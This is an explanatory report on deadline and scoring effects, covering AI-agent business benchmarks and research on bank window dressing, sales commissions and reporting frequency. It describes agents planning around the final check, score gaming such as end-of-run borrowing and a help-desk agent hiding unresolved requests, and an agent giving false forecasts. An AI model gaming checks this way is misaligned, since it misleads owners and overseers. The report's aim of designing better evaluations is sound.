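Models that don't know when a game will end have little reason to change their behaviour in its last round. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) ran a prisoner's dilemma that always lasted 15 rounds, but showed the players only the current round number. Cooperation stayed between 89 and 95% through round 15. The paper's first version compared this with the prediction for a game with a known end, but the corrected version drops the comparison because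 players can't reason backwards from a final round they don't know. The study used different models and conditions from Affonso's, so the contrast is only suggestive. A direct test would give the same model the same game with and without an announced end.

### Simulated companies with a closing date

In these games, the agent can see every payoff in advance. Running a company is harder, because many decisions cost money immediately and bring uncertain results weeks later. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had language models manage a simulated software company, NovaMind, for 500 days. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and support, and negotiates with business clients. Customers pay every 30 days and leave if the product no longer seems worth its price. The score is the company's cash at the end, and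 the run stops if cash falls below zero.

Each model had three attempts. The table gives the final cash of its best one.

| Agent | Attempts that went bankrupt | Final cash, best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.63 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.31 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.40 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $0.03 million |
| Simple program with fixed rules | – | $15.76 million |

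GPT-5.5 reached $6.58 million mid-run but had about $33,000 at the end of its one completed attempt. A score based on its best result at any point in the run would have been at least $6.58 million, more than Opus 4.8 had at the end. The losses look like a failure to foresee or control what was happening to the company. They can't be a case of moving costs past the deadline, because they came before the check and lowered GPT-5.5's own score.

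GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to interpret. It gained customers faster than the other leading models but had none left by day 420, and it finished second with $11.31 million. Claude Opus 4.8 also lost all its customers, around the middle of its run, after switching from growth to what Chen and colleagues call harvesting. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week.

Sol's run resembles Harvest in the earlier business example, where the manager earns money at first by using up what the business needs later. But the published account doesn't say that Sol let its customers go because of the deadline, and the timing counts against that explanation. A customer who stayed on day 420 would have paid at least two more bills before day 500. If those customers had been profitable, an agent maximizing its closing cash should have kept them. Sol may have decided that they cost more than they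 paid, or it may have lost them to competitors, who raise customers' expectations throughout the simulation.

### A plan for the last five weeks

Fable 5's records contain clearer signs of planning around dates. On day 469, it wrote a program to forecast its cash through the final week. The program cut weekly spending on operations, which pays for reliability and customer support, by 80%, from $35,000 to $28,000, then $14,000 and finally $7,000. Its central assumption was that 85% of customers renew when their bill is due, in which case the number of customers would fall by only about a fifth over the same period.

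Cutting support near the end fits the logic of the workshop that closes after its last month. Good support helps keep customers, but a customer who renews after day 500 adds nothing to the score.

The forecast also included a switch to a cheaper and weaker AI model for NovaMind's product in one of the five weeks. That week, 325 of about 7,000 customers were due to renew, with an assumed renewal rate of 8%. The other customers would also get the weaker product, but customers in this simulation decide whether to stay only when their bill is due. Based on the program's figures, the switch would save about $133,000 in computing costs and lose about $39,000 in payments that week. Fable 5 had therefore planned around two kinds of checkpoint, the end of the simulation and customers' renewal dates.

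The program shows what Fable 5 considered, but not whether it carried out every step. It also doesn't show that Fable 5 would treat a real company this way. Fable 5's task was to finish with as much cash as possible, and nobody in the simulation needs NovaMind after day 500.

A closing date also affects how much stock a company should order. In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), eight companies share one market for 500 days. Deliveries take 5 to 10 days, so goods ordered in the last days might arrive too late to sell. Stopping orders around day 490 would be sensible if the company really closed on day 500, but it would leave a continuing business without stock. But low stock at the end wouldn't prove that an agent had planned for the closing date. GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first, repeatedly trimmed its stock and unused capacity as part of its normal management.

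### The same company with a 50-day limit

Chen and colleagues also told agents to maximize cash over 50 days instead of 500. None of the models finished with more than its starting $1 million.

Fable 5's best long run suggests why 50 days is difficult. Its cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 as it paid for advertising, development and capacity, but later grew to $12.63 million. It was the most successful attempt by any model, yet it would have looked like a failure if checked on day 30, just as Invest ranks last when checked at month 3.

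The short version doesn't show whether the agents adjusted to the nearer deadline. They may have invested as if they had 500 days, or they may have cut their spending and still failed to earn enough before the deadline. To find out, an evaluator could compare how much the same model spends on slow projects during the first 50 days of each version. An agent that plans for the stated limit should spend less on them in the short version.

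### What closing cash leaves out

Cash on day 500 doesn't include future payments from existing customers, the quality of the product, the company's reputation, unfinished research or unresolved complaints. Two companies with the same cash can therefore be worth very different amounts to someone who takes them over the next day.

Cash can also be misleading about the past, because an agent can choose when to pay and when to collect. *Business Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents trade in an online marketplace, uses a broader score to prevent this:

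final assets = cash + 0.97 × money held until sales settle + 0.97 × unpaid customer invoices + 0.85 × stock − unpaid bills − loans

The table shows how four actions on the last day would change each score, assuming the formula counts stock at its purchase price.

| Last-day action | Change in cash | Change in final assets |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow 100 | +100 | 0 |
| Pay a supplier's bill of 100 | −100 | 0 |
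| Buy stock for 100 | −100 | −15 |
| Sell stock that cost 100 for 90 | +90 | +5 |

If the score counts only cash, an agent can raise it by 100 by borrowing 100 just before the end, and paying 100 in bills on time lowers it by the same amount. The broader formula removes both incentives. It still doesn't count customer loyalty or reputation, so an agent can raise its score by using them up.

Other benchmarks count different assets in the final score. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) adds up the bank account, the balance on the sales platform and the money from sales that haven't settled yet. In CEO Arena, the score is cash plus what the stock would fetch in a clearance sale, minus the company's starting value. Yan and colleagues recalculated all 216 company results without the stock, and the ranking of the agents stayed the same. They didn't test whether adding the value of customers or reputation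 would change it.

The two versions of Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business, also use different scores. The first, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson published in 2025, used net worth, which includes unsold stock. The second uses only the money balance after one simulated year, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's description of the benchmark.

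The change in scoring matters most near the end of the year. Suppose an agent buys drinks for $100 in the last week and sells half of them for $90. Its balance falls by $10, but it still has drinks that cost $50, so a net-worth score that counts stock at cost rises by $40. A score that counts only the balance falls by $10, so under that score the agent should let its stock run down before the year ends. An agent that runs the business well can therefore finish with a low balance if it doesn't prepare for the closing date.

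Comparing results from the two versions wouldn't show how much the scoring rule changes agents' behaviour, because the second version also introduced dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. To isolate the rule's effect, an evaluator would have to run one version under both rules and tell the agents which rule applied.

### Paying for revenue that brings no profit

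One benchmark tries to include the value of the continuing business. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) asks agents to manage a company's finances without running out of cash. The final score is:

score = 5 × revenue over the last twelve months + closing cash − 5,000 × number of tool calls

The first term is a terminal value, so an agent now loses five points for every dollar of final-year revenue it loses by driving customers away. But the term counts revenue rather than profit. An extra dollar of revenue adds 5 points to the first term and 1 to cash, so an agent gains by spending anything up to $6 to bring it in, as long as the cash lasts. It could win by selling at a large loss, which whoever took over the company would have to stop doing.

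Fable 5's forecast for NovaMind shows how far apart revenue and profit can be. NovaMind billed its roughly 7,000 customers about $1.18 million in one round. At that rate, yearly revenue would exceed $14 million, and at five times revenue the business would be worth more than $70 million. Yet the central forecast was that cash would rise by only about $16,000 over the last five weeks, even after the planned cuts, because serving the customers cost nearly as much as they paid.

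This also makes it harder to judge Sol's empty customer list. Losing those customers cost a later owner very little if they were as unprofitable as Fable 5's seem to have been by then, but it gave up most of the company's value if Sol could have served them at a good profit. The closing cash and the number of customers aren't enough to tell which is true. An evaluator would need to estimate the profit from keeping the customers, or run the simulation past day 500 with a new manager and see what the company earns.

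### Costs that appear after software passes its tests

Similarly, a program can pass every test and still be difficult to change. Suppose an agent can add a feature in two hours by copying code from elsewhere in the program, or in five hours by reorganizing the code first. Both versions work, but each later change to the copied code takes an extra hour because the programmer has to repeat it in several places.

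| Later changes | Total hours with copied code | Total hours with reorganized code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 12 | 5 |

The totals count only the original work and the extra hours. A test at delivery favours copying, which is the right decision if the program will need fewer than three more changes. An evaluator who stops at delivery can't tell whether the agent judged this correctly.

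An evaluator can measure how much an agent's earlier code hinders later work by having the agent keep extending its own program as the requirements change. Its progress may slow because the earlier code gets in the way or because the later requirements are harder. To separate the two, the evaluator can give the same late change to an agent that starts from a well-built version of the program. This is the same idea as replacing the first of four repairs with a sound one and rerunning the rest.

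A paired design can compare two authors, such as a person and an agent. Each writes a program for the same specification, and both programs must pass the same tests. The evaluator then randomly assigns maintainers to one program or the other, without telling them who wrote it, and asks them all to make the same change. Differences in the maintainers' time, success or new errors then come from the programs. Without random assignment, better programmers might choose the cleaner code. The tests should also check that old features still work after the change, or a maintainer could save time by breaking them.

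The result will depend on who does the maintenance. An agent that can read a whole program in seconds may lose little time on duplicated code that would confuse a person. The same shortcut can therefore cost a company much less if it uses agents for all its maintenance.

Even a large difference in maintenance effort wouldn't show why the agent took the shortcut. The agent might know that copied code will cause trouble and copy it anyway because the tests can't detect it. Or it might not know that anyone will need to change the program.

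### Deliberate deferral or lack of foresight

These two explanations call for different remedies. An agent that lacks foresight needs better forecasts or more experience of late consequences. Better forecasts could make a deferring agent worse, because it could more precisely delay bad consequences until after the last check. That agent needs a score that includes those later consequences.

An evaluator can separate the explanations by changing one part of the task at a time and running it again.

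| Change to the task | Agent that defers deliberately | Agent that lacks foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Announce a later check | Avoids the cost or moves it past the new date | Makes the same choice |
| Explain the later cost but keep the same check | Makes the same choice | Changes its plan if it cares about later results |
| Ask for a forecast before the choice | Can predict the cost | Doesn't predict it |

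None of these is enough alone. An agent may ignore an explanation of later harms because it doesn't understand the explanation, or because it never cared about anything after the check. A deferring agent could give a false forecast to hide what it knows. Asking for a forecast may also prompt an agent to think about consequences it would otherwise have missed, so the evaluator should ask a separate copy that faces the same decision.

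Chen and colleagues collected some evidence on foresight by asking agents every week to predict their cash four weeks later. In the first month, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20. The three weaker models went bankrupt in every attempt, and poor foresight is a plausible reason. But accurate four-week forecasts don't prove that an agent could foresee the effects of a decision over several months, or show that it used its forecasts to push costs past the end of the evaluation.

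For Sol, the most useful experiment would be to change the announced length of the simulation. Three groups of runs could have stated limits of 500, 700 and 1,000 days, with everything else the same. The deadline is probably not why Sol loses its customers if it loses them around day 420 in all three groups, but it probably is if Sol keeps them much longer when the limit is later. The evaluator would need many runs in each group, because Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in two of its three attempts and a single successful run may not be typical.

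A version of the same test takes less work to run in the games. If the announced end moves from round 10 to round 6 or round 14 and Gemini 3 Pro's defections move with it, the model is responding to the announced end, though it might still be applying a rule it has read about. A harder test would avoid the words "last round" and use an unfamiliar task in which the agent has to work out for itself that a certain action has no consequences before the check.

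An agent that plans around a deadline hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. The agents in CEO-Bench had instructions to maximize closing cash, and letting the company decline at the end can be the best way to follow them. To learn whether an agent would defer costs against its owner's wishes, an evaluator has to tell it that the company will continue and that its later condition matters, while still scoring only the cash on the closing date. If the agent correctly predicts that cutting customer support in the last month will cause damage and cuts it anyway, it has put the score ahead of what the owner asked for. If it cuts support but predicts no damage, it has made a mistake that a later check would reveal but might not prevent.

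## Evidence from people and institutions judged at fixed dates

Banks, scientists, salespeople and company managers worked under fixed evaluation dates long before AI agents did. In some cases the rule or frequency of evaluation differed while the work stayed similar, so researchers could estimate the evaluation's effect. Banks provide the closest field test for comparing endpoint scoring with path scoring, because some regulators measure a bank's leverage ratio on one day and others average it over the quarter.

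### How a bank can look safer for a day

A bank's leverage ratio is its capital (mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses) divided by its total exposure (roughly all its assets plus some further commitments). Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, sets a minimum of 3%, so a bank with exposure of 1,000 needs capital of at least 30.

Banks can reduce their exposure most easily in the repo market. In a repo (repurchase agreement), a bank sells a security such as a government bond and promises to buy it back soon, often the next day, for slightly more. This is in effect a loan secured by the bond. The bond stays on the bank's books and the loan adds cash to them, so the bank's exposure grows. If a bank with an exposure of 1,000 lets repos worth 100 expire just before the quarter ends and takes out new ones the next day, its exposure falls to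 900 for one day.

A regulator who reads the ratio on that day gets 30/900, or 3.33%. A regulator who averages exposure over a 90-day quarter gets 30/998.9, or 3.003%. To report 3.33% under averaging, the bank would have to keep its exposure at 900 for the whole quarter.

This practice is called window dressing. The Basel Committee's *Statement on leverage ratio window-dressing behaviour* (2018) explains that banks must meet the minimum leverage ratio at all times but calculate the ratio they publish at quarter-end, although some jurisdictions require averages. In 2017, banks from the euro area, Switzerland and Japan reported the ratio as of the last day of the quarter, while US and UK banks used daily averages for most parts of it, according to *Regulatory Incentives and Quarter-End Dynamics in the Repo Market* (Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, 2017).

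### Which banks cut back

In *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, Munyan (2015) measured daily borrowing in a large part of the US repo market from July 2008 to July 2014. All the banks traded in the same market, but US banks had to report quarterly averages as well as quarter-end figures, while non-US banks reported only quarter-end figures.

| Banks' home region | Usual repo borrowing ($ billion) | Change on last day of quarter ($ billion) | Change (%) |
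|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 855.7 | −150.9 | −18 |
| Japan | 43.0 | −8.8 | −20 |
| United States | 724.9 | −11.2 | −2 |

European banks cut their borrowing at all 24 quarter-ends from 2008 to mid-2014. More than half of the cut had reversed by the first business day of the new quarter, and European borrowing didn't change at the end of other months. US banks' borrowing rose at 13 of the quarter-ends and fell at 11, and the US change is too small to distinguish from zero.

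Munyan's findings suggest that lenders didn't cause the fall in repos by withdrawing their cash. Money market funds, which are among the main lenders, do lose some money at quarter-end when their own investors take it out, but Munyan found that these outflows were less than a tenth the size of the fall. The funds were also left with about $20 billion they couldn't invest, whereas cash would have been scarce if lenders had caused the fall. Non-US banks that were more indebted in the previous quarter also tended to cut their repos more.

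The timing of the cuts also suggests that the banks planned around the reporting date. In *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, Bassi, Behn and colleagues studied 36 large euro area banks from September 2016 to June 2021. Two-week repos began to fall 10 or 11 trading days before the reporting date, one-week repos 5 or 6 days before, and overnight repos only in the last two days. Each decline began at about the point when a new repo of that length would still be open on the reporting date.

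These banks reduced their repos by about 12.5%, or €66 billion, before quarter-ends, and by up to 25%, or €132 billion, before year-ends. Banks with low leverage ratios cut more. The size of the cut did not depend on banks' risk-weighted capital ratios, which repos barely affect.

Banks also changed the measured number more than the activity behind it. In one part of the US market, a clearing house stands between all borrowers and lenders, and accounting rules let a bank offset what it lends there against what it borrows. Liberty Street Economics reports that European banks' net lending in this part of the market averaged about $33 billion on ordinary days and less than $0.25 billion at quarter-end, while their total trading fell by less than $20 billion. Munyan found that nearly all of the quarter-end cut was in repos backed by the safest securities, which banks can sell and buy back cheaply.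 The remaining repos were therefore riskier on average.

### When the ratio began to matter more

In *How Has Monetary and Regulatory Policy Affected Trading Relationships*, Anbil and Senyuz (2022) found that European dealers cut their borrowing more on the last day of the quarter once Basel III required banks to report a formal leverage ratio. The cut grew from about 11% to 30% of their borrowing, a difference of $122 billion. US dealers, who reported daily averages, still showed no significant pattern.

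In October 2014, regulators also changed the European calculation from an average of three month-end values to the quarter-end value alone. The leverage ratio itself came into force at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from this move from a path score to an endpoint score. *The financial sector* (BIS, 2018), from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a similar trend in later data. Euro area banks' year-end cuts in US repo borrowing grew from about $35 billion to more than $145 billion after they began to disclose the ratio in 2015. Swiss banks, which also reported quarter-end figures, behaved similarly, and the pattern was weaker among UK and US banks.

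Comparing countries can't rule out the effects of other differences between their banks, such as taxes or other regulations. In *What Happens on Quarter-Ends in the Repo Market*, Bostrom, Bowman and colleagues (2025) point out that window dressing is older than the leverage ratio and that dealers also cut back at many month-ends, when European banks don't report the ratio. They think several rules probably contribute, including the annual assessment of which banks are so large and connected that they must hold extra capital. That assessment mostly uses year-end figures, which may help explain why the cuts are larger in December.

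### What happened when the UK averaged every day

The UK changed the calculation for some dealers and not for others in the same market, which makes it a better test. In 2016, its largest banks calculated their assets for the leverage ratio as the average of three month-end values. From January 2017, they had to average the values for every day. In *Repo Market Functioning*, Van Horen and Kotidis (2018) compared the four repo dealers affected by this change with 12 whose rules stayed the same. They had records of almost every repo backed by UK government bonds. (Anbil and Senyuz date the switch to January 2016, but Van Horen and Kotidis describe the 2016 rules as a transition.)

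The four dealers cut their repos at each month-end under the old rule, but by much less under the new one. The other 12 dealers showed no such pattern before or after the change. The published chart stops in February 2017, so it covers only two month-ends under daily averaging. Both groups also cut their repos sharply at the end of December 2016, when taxes and other rules gave them further reasons to look small.

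The old rule was already a path score because it averaged three dates, but the banks knew those dates and could prepare for each one, so averaging alone didn't prevent window dressing. The dips shrank only when the average included every day.

Daily averaging also discouraged repos, which earn banks a small margin, because each one now raised the reported exposure on every day it was open. Van Horen and Kotidis compared how much cash the same clients placed with affected and unaffected dealers in the four weeks before and after the change, leaving out the days around New Year. Using the same clients matters because a fall could otherwise mean that some clients had less cash to lend. The affected dealers took less cash than the others did, and the reduction fell on their small clients, not their large ones.

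The unaffected dealers took on some of the small clients' business, and their share of it rose from 39% to 49%. If no other dealer had stepped in, small clients would have been able to place 32% less cash, a drop of £2.9 billion. A path score can therefore reduce useful activity as well as window dressing. The month-end rule let the four dealers run larger books on most days and shrink them three times a quarter, while the daily rule made them choose which clients were worth the space on their books all quarter.

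### What the snapshots hid

*Closing the blinds on banks' window dressing* (ECB, 2024), a post on the European Central Bank's blog, compares banks' quarter-end ratios with their averages over the quarter. The two differed by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points for several banks and by 0.9 points for one, which are large gaps relative to the 3% minimum.

Using year-end figures also lowered some banks' scores in the assessment of global importance by up to 15%. The post cites estimates that window dressing helped up to 13 banks reduce their capital requirements between 2014 and 2020, and that three of them avoided the list of globally important banks. Because the assessment compares banks with each other, one bank's window dressing can raise another's capital requirement.

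Large EU banks must now report quarterly averages and daily repo amounts as well as the quarter-end ratio. In December 2023, ECB supervisors required several banks to hold more capital, partly because their ratios varied so much around reporting dates. In March 2024, the Basel Committee proposed also using averages to assess banks' global importance.

The practice still existed in 2025. Bostrom and colleagues found that foreign banks' quarter-end cuts in US repo borrowing had stayed about the same size for three years, but their effect on interest rates had grown because the market had less spare cash. In September and December 2024, the gap between a benchmark repo rate and the rate the Federal Reserve pays on similar loans rose by as much as a quarter of a percentage point. An evaluation rule's effect on behaviour can therefore stay stable while the harm to others changes with conditions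 the evaluator doesn't control.

### Seeing the results of bets less often

Banks gained from changing what an outsider saw, but people in a betting experiment changed their choices according to how often they saw their own results. Gneezy and Potters (1997), in *An Experiment on Risk Taking and Evaluation Periods*, gave students 200 cents in each of nine rounds and let them bet any part of it. A bet had a one-third chance of winning 2.5 times the stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it, so each cent bet gained a sixth of a cent on average.

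One group chose a bet each round and then saw the result. The other group chose one bet for three rounds at a time and then saw the combined result. The first group bet 50.5% of their money on average, and the second bet 67.4%.

The proposed explanation is myopic loss aversion, which means that people mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains and judge each result as it arrives. A single bet loses 67% of the time. Three equal bets lose money overall only if all three fail, which happens about 30% of the time. Suppose someone counts each cent lost as 1.4 cents. For a stake of 1, a single bet is then worth

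2.5/3 − 1.4 × 2/3 = −0.10

When only the overall result counts, three bets together have average gains of 1.39 and average losses of 0.89, so they are worth 1.39 − 1.4 × 0.89, or about 0.14. This person would refuse each bet separately but accept all three together.

The second group in the experiment both saw results less often and couldn't revise their bets in between. Later experiments gave conflicting results about which of these matters more. Bellemare and colleagues (2005) found that changing the information alone was enough to produce the effect, while Langer and Weber (2008) found that the length of the commitment mattered more. Experience doesn't seem to remove the effect, since Haigh and List (2005) found that it was stronger among professional traders than among students.

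An agent that maximized its average total would bet everything in both groups. More frequent scores would make such an agent more cautious only if the scoring rule itself weighted losses more heavily than gains. A language model might still copy the human pattern from its training text, but we can't determine whether it does from experiments on people.

### Research funding that tolerates failure

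*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people instead of specific projects. Its appointments last five years, the first review is lenient, and scientists who aren't renewed get time to wind down their work. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually funds projects with defined aims, on shorter cycles, and is less forgiving when they fail.

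The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The researchers gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier careers resembled those of the HHMI scientists. They estimated that HHMI funding raised the number of papers scientists published by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before their appointment. We would expect more hits and more flops if the scientists took greater risks.

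Selection is the main rival explanation. HHMI tries to choose scientists who are about to do exceptional work, and its committees may see promise that doesn't appear in publication records. Weighting can correct only for differences the researchers could measure. Even if selection explains none of the gap, the longer evaluation period may not explain all of it, because HHMI scientists also had more freedom to change direction and received prestige and feedback from leading colleagues.

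### Closing deals before the quarter ends

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a large software company whose salespeople earned a higher commission rate as their sales within a quarter grew. Their sales totals reset to zero each quarter.

For example, a seller might earn 5% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 15% on anything above that. Two $1 million deals earn the seller $100,000 if they close in different quarters, but $200,000 if they close in the same one. Even if the seller cuts the second price by 20% to bring that deal forward, the commission is $50,000 + 15% of $800,000, or $170,000. The seller earns $70,000 more, while the company receives $200,000 less from the customer and pays the extra commission.

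Larkin found that salespeople did time their deals this way and accepted much lower prices in quarters when they would gain from closing them. He estimated that this mispricing cost the company 6 to 8% of its revenue. He also tested whether the company itself had offered discounts to win over customers who were reluctant to pay full price, and concluded that this didn't explain the pattern.

A customer who gets an early discount keeps the lower price after the checkpoint, whereas a bank's one-day cut in repos reverses. Averaging the seller's position over the quarter would not fix this, because it would reward early deals even more. A constant commission rate would remove the bonus for putting two deals in the same quarter, although a seller might still prefer to be paid sooner.

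### How often companies report

Evidence is mixed on whether quarterly reporting makes managers focus on each report instead of planning for the company's long-run results. Critics of the practice think it does, because managers fear that a weak quarter will lower the share price or get them fired.

Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018), in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, studied American companies between 1950 and 1970, when many moved from annual to half-yearly reports and then to quarterly ones. Companies that began to report more often reduced their investment considerably compared with those that didn't. The researchers thought short-sightedness explained this better than closer scrutiny stopping wasteful spending, because efficiency and sales growth fell afterwards.

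Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal found no such effect in a study of the UK, which began to require quarterly reports in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Investment didn't change significantly when companies had to start reporting quarterly. But the UK rule let companies describe their quarter in words without publishing full accounts, so it may have put less pressure on managers than the American reports did. It is also hard to learn what stopping would do, because fewer than 10% of companies had stopped by the end of 2015.

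The US may provide a new test. In May 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2026) proposed letting public companies file half-yearly reports instead of quarterly ones. The public could comment until July 6, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Floats Twice-a-Year Reporting to Ease Company Burdens* (2026). Companies would choose their own schedule, which creates the same problem as the research grants. Those with long projects may be more likely to choose half-yearly reports, so a simple comparison could overstate the schedule's effect on investment by including investment they would have made anyway.

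### Which findings could apply to AI agents

The banking and sales cases depend on three conditions that an AI agent could also face: the date is known, the number is easy to change, and somebody gains from changing it. For example, if an agent runs a help desk and is scored on the number of unresolved requests at the end of each month, it could mark requests as resolved on the last day and reopen them the next morning. Using the daily average instead would remove almost all the benefit of doing this, as it did for a one-day cut in repos. But the agent might then reject difficult requests all month, as UK dealers took less cash from small clients.

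An evaluator who runs the same requests under both rules should look at the score and, as the banking studies did, at the days just before and after the check. If requests disappear on the 31st and return on the 1st, the agent has changed the measure without doing the work. A record of each request would show whether the ones that return are the ones that disappeared.

The effects seen in people and institutions are unlikely to be the same size in AI agents. A bank pays to replace repos and risks annoying its clients, and a seller needs a customer who will sign early. An agent that can change thousands of records in seconds may face no comparable constraint. But an agent without money or a position of its own doesn't gain from a bonus as a seller does, so its reason to raise the score would have to come from its instructions or its training.

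Careers matter even more in the research and reporting cases. A scientist whose grant isn't renewed may lose a laboratory, and a manager may lose a job, so both have reasons to avoid slow or risky projects even if they believe in them. Many AI agents have nothing similar at stake within a task. Telling such an agent that failure is acceptable may therefore change little if its training still gives no reward for a failed long project. Developers who want it to attempt long projects could instead make the rewards for a few large successes big enough to outweigh many failures, and wait long enough to see which projects succeed.
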